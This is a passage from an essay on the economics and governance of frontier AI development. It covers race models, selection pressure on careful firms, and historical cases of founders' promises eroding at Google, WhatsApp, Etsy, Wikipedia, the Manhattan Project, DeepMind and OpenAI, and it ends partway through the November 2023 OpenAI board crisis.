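A company that no one can take over still has rivals. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can move faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has five variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and μ.
- μ is high when skill matters much more than risk-taking, and low when cutting precautions gives a big advantage.
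- s is a team's level of precaution, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). It is the only thing a team chooses.
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

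Suppose two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and both start with precautions s. If one team cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth es to the team, so its expected gain is εes/μ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of ε/2. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(2e). If μ/(2e) is above 1, they take complete precautions.

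When μ is 1 and each team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster (e = 1), both teams settle at s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If they mind a rival's success half as much (e = 0.5) at the same μ, both take complete precautions and there is no disaster.

If everyone instead knows everyone's capability, a runner-up that is behind by Δ can overtake only by taking at least Δ less precaution than the leader. Overtaking becomes more attractive as the leader takes more precaution, and it becomes worthwhile once the leader's precaution level s exceeds Δ/e, so the leader goes no higher than that. With a lead of 0.2, its precaution level is at most 0.2 if e is 1, and at most 0.4 if e is 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 1.

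| Teams | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Risk rises with the number of teams in every column of the table, although Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can reduce it when μ is high and each team knows only its own capability. Risk always falls as enmity falls. The model therefore contradicts the strong claim, because the same number of teams with the same technology face very different risks depending on the enmity between them. It fits the bounded claim better. When no one knows any capabilities and μ is 1, two teams take complete precautions if enmity is no higher than a half, but five teams do so only if it is no higher than a fifth.

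But even a well-meaning founder has high enmity (e) if she believes that only her company will use powerful AI well. Dario Amodei has written that not building the technology could place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", as NPR reported. Someone who sincerely holds that view has a moral reason to want to win. Money can raise e too, since a company with huge computing bills loses a great deal if a rival takes its customers.

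Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same e, so their model can't show what one considerate team achieves among hostile ones. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a similar race among three labs, each choosing how much of its computing to spend on making models more capable. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have at stake. In the model, racing labs take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared rule would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

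These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set how strongly the prize motivates the labs so that they would choose the assumed racing speed. Under those assumptions, competition for the prize accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk. The rest comes from each lab ignoring the danger it creates for the others. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the share due to competition falls to 44%. A lab that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than the common rule does, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

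### When the racers would suffer too

One objection to race models is that a company that would itself suffer from a disaster has a selfish reason to be careful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows when this reason is enough. In its model, two firms that care only about profit choose how fast to advance and can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

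Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the risk is low and only restraint is stable when it is high. In between, the firms could settle into either. Patience and faster safety research make restraint more likely. The firms in the model do not need good intentions to show restraint, but they must expect a disaster to harm them too. Many harms from AI do not meet that condition. For example, an AI model that helps a stranger commit fraud may barely affect its developer's profits.

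*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. In the model, if there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, presumably because each thinks another will get there if it stops.

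*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing isn't in a racer's own interest, because it increases several risks, offers less than its supporters expect and makes opponents more likely to race as well. The paper therefore disputes that developers face the prisoner's dilemma that people who favour racing usually describe, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantages of moving first can lead competing firms to release AI too early, but also that firms may hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments.

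The models also differ on secrecy. In the week that Anthropic listed, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference that the rivalry between AI developers was a "race dynamic in the fog of war", NPR reported. He called this "a bad thing" and said it was a time for more caution. A chief executive has reason to blame the race for decisions that are partly his own, but he is probably right that developers can't see clearly how far ahead their rivals are.

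According to Armstrong and colleagues, teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. Real companies know a good deal about their own models, so Altman's fog is closer to the column in which each team knows only its own capability. In the table, letting teams know each other's capabilities as well lowers the risk when enmity is 0.5 and makes no difference when it is 1. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Their result is the better guide, and it favours openness about unreleased models, because their firms keep watching and responding to each other, as AI companies do, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their precautions only once.

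Runners-up are also tempted to cut precautions when people play the game. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had individuals choose between safe and unsafe development, and found that falling behind led them to choose the unsafe option.

### How careful firms can lose ground without changing

Selection can shift a market toward careless firms even if no firm lowers its standards under pressure. Suppose that careful and careless firms each start with half the market. Careful firms grow 2.5-fold a year because they delay some releases for testing, while careless firms grow 3-fold. The careful firms' share falls to 45% after one year and about 29% after five. By then they are nearly 100 times their original size, and their staff may be as committed as ever, but most of the world's AI comes from careless firms.

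When careful and careless firms start with equal market shares, the careful firms' later share depends only on the ratio of the two growth rates. After t years it is 1/(1 + 1.2^t), where 1.2 is the careless firms' annual growth (3-fold) divided by the careful firms' (2.5-fold). These rates are illustrative, and fairly small changes to them reverse the result. If customers value safety enough to raise the careful firms' growth to 3.3-fold, their share rises to about 62% in five years. Accidents can also close the growth gap. *To regulate or not* (2019), a model of how developers behave in an AI race, assumes that careless developers move faster but bear the risk themselves. In this example, the careful firms would keep their half of the market if one in six careless firms failed each year.

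Amodei is betting that customers will pay for safety. NPR quotes his aim "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than either rate in the example, but this doesn't show that customers paid for safety, since many may have wanted a model that writes good code. Customers also have more reason to pay for safety that protects them, such as a model that does not leak their data, than for safety that protects strangers.

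*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. Competition generally leads those firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, but the supplier may spend too little because others keep part of the value its spending creates. Customer demand may therefore improve the safety of finished products more than the safety of the frontier models they are built on.

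Hart and Zingales add that tougher competition can make shareholders more willing to choose the clean option. Suppose a company sells a million units at $100 each. Each unit costs $80 to make cleanly, or $60 to make in a way that does $30 million of damage in total. Clean production earns $20 million and dirty production $40 million, so a shareholder votes for clean if her λ is above two-thirds. If competition pushes the price down to $70, clean production would lose money, so the clean option is to close. Staying open and dirty now earns only $10 million, so she votes to close if her λ is above a third. The clean option wins her vote at a lower λ, but closing the company leaves the market to others. Hart and Zingales note that managers and workers might care enough about the company's survival to persuade shareholders to vote the other way.

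### Beliefs instead of incentives

All these models assume that people understand the danger and respond to it sensibly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, doubt that this describes the AI companies. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they consider explanations such as the race to be "somewhat overdoing things", though they see some truth in them. For example, an engineer may think that leaving a company would hardly change the odds of disaster, while staying brings a high salary.

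Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on ordinary human failings. AI researchers have grown used to risks that other engineers would refuse. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%, whereas bridge designers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Founders tend to be optimists who trust their own solution, and some may never have fully believed their own warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that OpenAI's founders included nobody who expected in 2015 that making a superhuman AI safe would be really hard. If so, selection affected who became a founder before any company had a rival.

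Their evidence is mostly anecdotes about scientists and their own conversations with people who now run AI companies, and they offer parts of it as guesses. Optimism can also add to the effect of competition, since a team that underestimates the danger will cut more precautions in the same race. The explanations predict different responses to an agreement among rivals to slow down. A company that moved fast only because of the race should slow down willingly, while an over-optimistic one would see little reason to. AI companies may hesitate to make such an agreement for fear of competition law, as Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

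## Historical cases: Google, WhatsApp, Etsy, Wikipedia and the atomic scientists

An economic model treats people's aims as fixed, but real founders change their minds, sell their companies or leave. In the five cases below, people stated an aim and then came under pressure to drop it. Google, WhatsApp and Etsy had investors, and the atomic scientists worked for the US Army. Wikipedia had neither investors nor a government employer, and it has stayed free of advertising.

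### Google and advertising

Sergey Brin and Larry Page objected to advertising while they were doctoral students at Stanford, before they founded Google. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". In their prototype, one of the top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers. A search engine that sold advertising to phone companies would have trouble defending that result to them.

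Google's founders worried most about bias too slight to notice, such as a small boost for friendly companand a small penalty for competitors. They expected the market to tolerate such bias because even experts found search engines hard to evaluate. As a remedy, they proposed a competitive search engine that was transparent and stayed in the academic world. Public bodies, including the National Science Foundation and the Pentagon's research agency, were funding the founders' own search engine.

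Google needed far more machines to serve the whole world than a research grant could buy, so it raised venture capital in 1999 and began selling advertisements the next year. By the time it went public in 2004, advertising was its main source of revenue. Google's *Founders' IPO Letter* contains the motto "Don't be evil" and a promise to label advertisements and take no payment for search results. The promise addressed the cruder part of the 1998 warning.

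In the letter, Page also explained a share structure meant to protect the mission. Insiders' shares carried ten votes each and the public's carried one. As a result, Page, Brin and the chief executive, Eric Schmidt, would hold 37.6% of the votes, and executives and directors as a group would hold 61.4%. Page wrote that this structure would help Google meet its responsibility to the world.

Regulators later found the subtler kind of bias in Google's search results. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for promoting its own shopping comparison service and demoting rivals, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. Also in 2024, US judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He cited a 2020 internal study that found Google would not lose search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse. That finding reflects Google's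 lack of rivals as much as its dependence on advertisers.

The best alternative explanation is that only advertising could have paid for free search on this scale. A university search engine might have stayed honest, but also small. Brin and Page may also have sincerely decided that labelled, relevant advertisements removed the conflict they had described. Either way, they had foreseen the temptation in detail, and their company was still exposed to it.

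### Project Maven and the weapons pledge

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stop, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that dozens resigned, while Gizmodo, which broke the news of the resignations, counted about a dozen.

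Google soon said it would not renew the contract, as *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons* reported. In June 2018 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published seven principles for AI and a list of uses the company would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google also promised to keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue. Greene (2018), in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, told customers that the company would forgo certain government contracts.

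Pichai called the principles "concrete standards", but their wording was open to interpretation. Software that identifies vehicles in drone footage doesn't itself injure anyone, so a determined manager could have claimed that Maven complied with the principles.

The concession also cost Google little. Leaked internal emails put its initial share of the contract at $15 million and the hoped-for budget at $250 million a year. Even the larger sum was about 0.2% of the 2017 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which was $111 billion. Losing AI researchers whom rivals wanted to hire could have cost more. That October, Google gave up a potentially larger sum when it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said that the work might conflict with its principles, but also that it lacked some of the required security certifications, so it might not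 have won anyway.

The pledge lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 Google's *Responsible AI* replaced the principles with three broad tenets and dropped the list of excluded uses without saying so. Google cited a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. It still promised to respect widely accepted principles of international law and to weigh benefits against risks. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that Pichai had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier. The privacy group EPIC called the change a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). A year later, Google (2026) still described the revised principles as its guide.

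Other shareholders could not have forced this change, because Page and Brin still held just over half the votes after giving up their executive posts in 2019. The structure they had designed to protect Google's values was still in place when Google dropped the pledge, and it gave them the power to keep the pledge without obliging them to use it.

Google's staff also had less leverage than in 2018. In 2024 the company dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Rivals relaxed their own limits on military work that year, which left Google's list unusual. The US government also had unusual power over Google because it was pursuing two antitrust cases against the company, though no public evidence connects the cases to the pledge.

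The strongest alternative explanation is that Google honestly changed its mind. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 persuaded many people in the industry that democracies needed military AI, and Google's stated reasons fit that view. But sincere changes of mind should sometimes cost a company money, and this one opened a market to Google. Anthropic's refusal in 2026 to lift its restrictions for the Pentagon shows that an AI company could choose differently, even if it meant losing a customer.

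### WhatsApp's promise and its price

Jan Koum and Brian Acton had spent a combined 20 years at Yahoo, which depended on advertising revenue. When they launched the messaging service WhatsApp in 2009, they charged users $1 a year after a free first year. Koum kept a note from Acton on his desk that read "No Ads! No Games! No Gimmicks!" He explained the no-ads policy to users in a 2012 post, which Mother Jones' *WhatsApp, Bought by Facebook for $19 Billion, Promotes a Radical Anti-Corporate Message* (2014) reprinted.

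In 2014 WhatsApp's founders sold the company to Facebook for $19 billion, which had risen to $22 billion by the time the deal closed. *WhatsApp Milestone*, a post by its main investor, Sequoia Capital, reported Facebook's assurance that the service would stay free of advertising. In WhatsApp's *Setting the record straight*, co-founder Jan Koum told users that he would not have made the deal if it had meant changing the company's values. DeepMind's founders, who sold their company to Google the same year, also relied on assurances from the buyer.

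The price made the promise hard to keep. *WhatsApp Co-Founder Brian Acton Repeats Call to Delete Facebook* (Sherman, 2019) describes a talk in which Acton told students that a billion users paying $1 a year would bring in $1 billion. At that rate, Facebook would need 22 years to recover what it had paid for WhatsApp, even with no running costs. In 2016 WhatsApp dropped the fee, explaining that it was too difficult to collect a dollar when many users had no payment card (Fortune, 2016). Later that year it decided to share user data with Facebook, a decision that *WhatsApp data sharing with Facebook* (Griffin, 2016) contrasts with Koum's 2012 post.

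Acton proposed charging tiny amounts for messages beyond a free allowance. Privacy International's *WhatsApp founder deletes Facebook and tries to atone* says Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, dismissed the idea with "It won't scale". Acton told Forbes in 2018 that he thought she meant the plan would not make as much money. Fox Business's *WhatsApp co-founder calls himself 'sellout' for $22B Facebook deal* reported that he left in September 2017 and gave up about $850 million in shares. Koum left the next year.

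According to the Forbes interview, a clause in the founders' contract let them claim all their remaining shares at once if Facebook began to earn money from WhatsApp without their consent. When Acton invoked the clause, Facebook's lawyers replied that the company was only exploring its options. Even if he had won, the clause would have compensated him without protecting users, who had no contract that kept advertisements out.

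Meta, formerly Facebook, introduced advertisements on WhatsApp in June 2025. *WhatsApp introduces ads, fulfilling a plan its cofounders hated* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that they would appear in the Updates tab, which 1.5 billion people used every day. WhatsApp extended them worldwide in February 2026, according to LatestLY's *WhatsApp Promoted Channels, Advertisement in Status Launched Globally To Enhance Business Discovery* (2026). Private chats remain free of advertisements, and WhatsApp was testing a paid ad-free option in parts of Europe, as The Hans India's *WhatsApp Expands Monetisation Push with Global Rollout of Status Ads* reported. Meta can claim to have kept one version of the promise, since the founders told users in 2014 to expect no advertisements "interrupting" their communication.

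The sale was the decision that mattered. Acton said his 50 employees, his investors and his own minority stake left him without "the full clout to say no". He gave this account after falling out with Facebook, but he had no obvious reason to invent it, since it makes him look weak.

WhatsApp might have ended up with advertisements anyway. Privacy International's *What the app?* points out that private messaging is expensive to run and that people aren't used to paying for it. Signal offers a partial test, because Acton backed it under a different structure. He gave $50 million to set up a foundation for Signal, a nonprofit messaging service that carries no advertising. But Signal is far smaller than WhatsApp, and money from the Facebook sale helped pay for it, so it doesn't show that an independent WhatsApp could have served billions of people.

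### Etsy's certificate

Etsy runs an online marketplace for handmade and vintage goods. In 2012 it earned B Corporation certification from B Lab, a nonprofit that scores companies on how they treat workers, communities and the environment. The certification is a private label, but B Lab also required certified companies to adopt the PBC legal form where their state offered it. Delaware began offering it in 2013, which gave Etsy, a Delaware company, until 2017 to convert.

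Etsy went public in April 2015 at $16 a share. The price nearly doubled on the first day but fell below $10 within a year, and the company lost $54 million in 2015 and about $30 million in 2016. Its founders no longer ran it and had no shares with extra votes. In spring 2017 the hedge fund black-and-white Capital, which owned about 2% of the company, publicly demanded lower costs and a review that might lead to a sale.

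On 2 May 2017 Etsy announced that it was replacing its chief executive, Chad Dickerson, with Josh Silverman and cutting 80 jobs. Further cuts brought the total to more than a fifth of the staff. David Gelles reported in *Inside the Revolution at Etsy* (New York Times, 2017) that the company had also dismantled the team in charge of its social and environmental work. Late that year Etsy decided not to become a public benefit corporation and let its B Corp certification lapse.

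Etsy's case is close to what Hart and Zingales call amoral drift, although nobody took the company over. Its low share price made a takeover possible, and the threat of one had a similar effect. Conversion would have required the holders of two-thirds of the shares to agree, and the board never asked them. In Hart and Zingales's model, voting is what lets shareholders act on their values, so without a vote we can't tell how Etsy's shareholders would have chosen.

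Critics of the old management can fairly reply that a company can be both badly run and socially responsible, and that Etsy's costs had grown too fast for its sales. Under Silverman, sales grew faster and the share price more than quadrupled by the end of 2018. Etsy also kept some of its social aims, and in 2019 it began paying to offset the carbon emissions from all its deliveries. But it certainly gave up an outside body's right to judge it and a legal duty to weigh interests besides those of shareholders, so its social commitments came to depend on whoever ran the company next.

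### The atomic scientists

Many of the physicists who built the first atomic bombs joined the work because they feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that it would not. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos that December, and historians know of no other scientist there who resigned for reasons of conscience. The rest carried on after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Their original reason was gone, but the project had momentum and a new target in Japan.

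Some scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory tried to influence how the government would use the bomb. In a report finished in June 1945, a committee led by James Franck, a Nobel laureate, argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for long, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed to prevent an arms race. The committee proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. A panel of four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, told the government that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war.

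Leo Szilard, who had helped start the project, then drafted a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had heard detailed surrender terms and refused them. Seventy people signed the version dated 17 July. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held the petition for several days, and Truman almost certainly did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

The petition was dated the day after the first successful test. The Army could not have finished the bomb without its scientists, but by then it had a working design and needed them much less. Resource dependence theory would predict that people in this position lose influence once they deliver. AI researchers may have more lasting leverage, because a company always wants the next model.

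The scientists' protest may also have failed for two other reasons. First, they disagreed among themselves. In a July poll of 150 people at the Chicago laboratory, 46% favoured a military demonstration in Japan, followed by a new chance to surrender, and 15% favoured whatever use would be most effective. Only 13% wanted to keep the bomb out of combat. Second, the historian Barton Bernstein argued in *The Atomic Bombings Reconsidered* (1995) that American leaders had long assumed they would use the bomb and weren't looking for ways to avoid it. If he is right, even a united and earlier protest might have failed.

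The same people had more success a few months later. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have allowed military officers to help run atomic energy and imposed heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Scientists from Chicago, Los Alamos and other sites formed a federation, went to Washington and briefed senators and journalists. Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave control to a commission of five civilians. Alice Kimball Smith tells the story in *A Peril and a Hope* (1965).

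The scientists had the same values as before but more influence, because they could now speak in public, Congress was still undecided, and politicians needed someone to explain the subject. They also had allies, including Truman, who came to oppose the Army's bill. The best rival explanation is that civilian control would have won without them, because many politicians were wary of leaving so much power with the military in peacetime. The scientists probably helped to defeat the first bill, but Truman's support and the mood of Congress also contributed much to the outcome.

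The atomic scientists changed who made the decisions, but this had limited effects on what the government did. The civilian commission spent most of its effort making weapons. In 1949 its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered work on the bomb to go ahead anyway in January 1950, and the commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance in 1954.

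### Why Wikipedia has no advertising

Wikipedia began in 2001 as a project of Bomis, a company that sold web advertising. Wikipedia's founders, Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger, had no firm rule against advertisements at first, and in February 2002 Sanger mentioned that the site might carry some. Many volunteers on the Spanish edition left in protest and copied its articles to a new site, which for a time grew faster than the original. Wales then promised that Wikipedia would not carry advertising, and in 2003 he created a nonprofit, the Wikimedia Foundation, to own it.

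The volunteers could do this because Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy its articles. The foundation owns the name and the servers, but it can't stop the volunteers from taking the text elsewhere. Like superstakeholders, the volunteers are people the organisation can't do without. But they hold no shares, so advertising revenue would not make them richer.

Wikipedia also needs little money for its size. In the year to June 2023, the foundation spent about $3 million on internet hosting and $169 million in total. It received about $180 million, mostly in small donations from millions of people, so no single donor could force a change by withdrawing support. By contrast, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, has the same legal form and similar ideals but gets most of its income from Google, which pays to be the browser's default search engine.

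Wikipedia's record is weaker evidence for the power of good intentions than it seems. It has rarely had to choose between its values and raising capital, because volunteers do its most expensive work for free, an advantage no frontier AI company has.

The foundation's income has grown far beyond the cost of keeping the site online, and some volunteers accuse it of raising money for its own growth, much as the March of Dimes looked for a new disease to fight. The foundation answers that it also pays for engineers, legal defence and grants to volunteers. In 2022 editors of the English edition voted against the wording of its fundraising banners, which they thought exaggerated its financial need, and the foundation rewrote them.

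### Do open industries always close?

In *The Master Switch* (2010), Columbia law professor Tim Wu argues that American information industries go through a cycle. Hobbyists and small firms open up a new technology, then a single company or cartel takes control of it, until a new invention or the government ends that control.

In 1907, for example, independent companies served about half of American telephones. Theodore Vail, the head of AT&T, then bought many of them and made others depend on his long-distance lines. Wu presents him as sincerely believing that monopoly served the public. In film, independent producers such as Adolph Zukor escaped the patent cartel of Thomas Edison and his partners, then became the new establishment by building studios that controlled both film production and cinemas.

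Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours free markets, argued in a series of posts in 2010 that Wu blames markets for what governments did. Regulators protected AT&T from competition for decades, and in 1928 the Federal Radio Commission reassigned frequencies in a way that favoured large stations. This weakens the idea that industries become closed to competition without government help, though the cause matters less to people who have lost their choice of supplier.

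The recent cases support only part of Wu's thesis. Search fits it well, since Judge Mehta found that Google handled about 90% of general searches and in 2021 paid $26.3 billion to phone makers, browser developers and others to be their default search engine. Messaging fits less well. The US government sued to undo Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, but in November 2025 a judge ruled that Meta had no illegal monopoly, partly because of competition from TikTok. Amazon opened its own shop for handmade goods in 2015, so Etsy never controlled entry to its market.

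Wikipedia is the clearest exception. It dominates its field, yet anyone can copy the whole encyclopedia and start a rival, so an organization can dominate an industry without closing it to competitors.

Wu's cycle also has no timetable, so a defender can always say that an open industry has not closed yet. Testing the thesis requires specifying the conditions under which an industry closes. The cases suggest two, a high cost of entry and control over something that rivals cannot copy. Frontier AI meets the first, as telephone networks did, but only partly meets the second, since some developers publish their models for anyone to download.

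Wu's remedy is to separate the companies that create information, those that own the networks and those that control the public's access. AI has developed in the opposite direction, since Google invests in Anthropic, supplies it and competes with it.

### What famous cases leave out

All five cases are famous, and broken promises become famous more easily than kept ones. Suppose that 100 companies make a public promise and 20 break it. If journalists write about half of the broken promises and one in 20 of the kept ones, they will produce ten stories of failure and four of success. A reader who relies on those stories will conclude that about 71% of the companies broke their promises, when only 20% did. The numbers are invented, but any large difference in attention would also make broken promises seem more common than they are. The egg producer Vital Farms listed its shares in 2020 as a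 PBC with B Lab's certificate, and few people outside the food business noticed.

Companies that kept their promises and failed are even easier to forget. Ello, a social network that began in 2014 as an alternative to Facebook, became a public benefit corporation with a charter that forbade it to sell advertising or users' data, even under a new owner. It never attracted enough people to rival Facebook, and it went offline in 2023. A history of broken promises would leave Ello out, although the selection claim is about companies like it.

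The cases also lack a comparison with companies that promised nothing. Google kept its weapons pledge for more than six years, and WhatsApp went 11 years after its sale without advertisements, but both might have changed course sooner without a promise. To test whether the promises delayed these changes, a researcher would have to list companies and their promises before anyone knew the outcomes, then compare them with similar companies that had made none.

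## DeepMind and OpenAI: what became of their founding safeguards

The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI expected commercial pressure and tried to guard against it early. DeepMind's founders attached conditions to the sale of their company, as WhatsApp's founders did, while OpenAI's founders chose a legal structure without shareholders. Lawsuits and press reports have since revealed much of what both groups wrote and negotiated in private, so their motives are easier to judge than those of most founders.

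### DeepMind's place inside Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Google bought it in January 2014 for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports. The founders reportedly obtained promises that Google would not use their technology for military purposes and that an ethics board would oversee its use.

Google never disclosed who sat on the board or what powers it had. According to the journalist Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy* (2024), the board met only once, in 2015, at the offices of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Musk helped found OpenAI, a rival laboratory, a few months later. Because the board worked in secret, its members could not easily embarrass Google by objecting, and outsiders could not tell whether anyone consulted the board.

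DeepMind's leaders also wanted legal independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists a partial spinout among their proposals. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), they also sought a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the negotiations were over. An ethics board would review DeepMind's research and its uses, but senior Google executives would hold most of the seats.

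Resource dependence theory would have predicted this result. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of its debts that year. Nearly all its income came from other parts of Alphabet, Google's parent. The founders could threaten to resign, but they could not take the computers or the budget with them. Alphabet also had a reasonable objection, since its shareholders might have asked why it should keep funding a laboratory it could no longer direct.

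DeepMind had already lost a smaller safeguard in health care. It was developing Streams, an app that warned hospital staff of acute kidney injury, and promised never to connect patients' data to Google accounts or services. It also appointed a panel of independent reviewers, who published critical reports. In November 2018 Google announced that it would take over the Streams team, and the panel disbanded. Google told critics that the hospitals still controlled the data. Google may well have kept DeepMind's promise, but the panel best placed to check this no longer existed.

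Competition then changed what Google wanted from DeepMind. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, says AI companies seemed fairly cautious about releasing models until OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI hurried that launch because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Mallaby concludes that once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Hassabis told him "This is wartime" five months later.

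In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of both. He had failed to win independence for DeepMind, but he now had more say over Google's products than an independent DeepMind would have had. In February 2025 he co-signed the announcement in which Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons, publicly giving up a limit he had asked for in 2014. He may have changed his mind about military AI, as the announcement implied, or he may have had little choice about signing as the head of a division.

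### A nonprofit that needed billions

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded OpenAI in December 2015 with pledges of $1 billion, although it eventually collected only about $130 million in donations. As a nonprofit, it had no shares to sell. In its certificate of incorporation, quoted in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, OpenAI said that its technology would benefit the public and that it would seek to make it open source "when applicable".

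By 2017 OpenAI's founders had worked out that they would need billions of dollars' worth of computing, far more than donations could buy. Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all accepted that OpenAI should have a for-profit company, but they disagreed over who would control it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and to be chief executive, at least at first, and the others refused. He stopped his regular donations and left the board in February 2018. The episode is good evidence of structural pressure, because people who distrusted one another's ambitions still drew the same conclusion from the expected cost.

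In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles, which said that OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. The Charter also made an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

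In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, a credible promise of this kind would reduce the risk of disaster, because teams take more precautions when they are less opposed to a rival winning. But the Charter left OpenAI to decide whether a rival shared its values, took enough care and was close enough to AGI, and no rival could enforce the promise. Anthropic was an obvious candidate for it after 2021, yet the two companies kept competing for the same customers and researchers.

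In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company beneath the nonprofit. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they invested, and the nonprofit would get anything beyond that. The partnership agreement gave charitable purposes priority over profit. OpenAI's website advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", and OpenAI promised that licences for AGI would benefit the nonprofit and humanity rather than investors. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

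Staff moved to the new company and received equity. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and had committed about $13 billion by early 2023, much of which observers believe was in computing credits. The safeguards limited what investors could earn and which directors could vote, but not how much staff and Microsoft stood to lose if the directors used their power.

### Five days in November 2023

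By November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI, and Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were outside directors. On 17 November Sutskever and the outside directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. In a deposition two years later, Sutskever said he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another.

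Neither investors nor staff had any legal power to overrule the board. They had other levers, which they used over the next four days.

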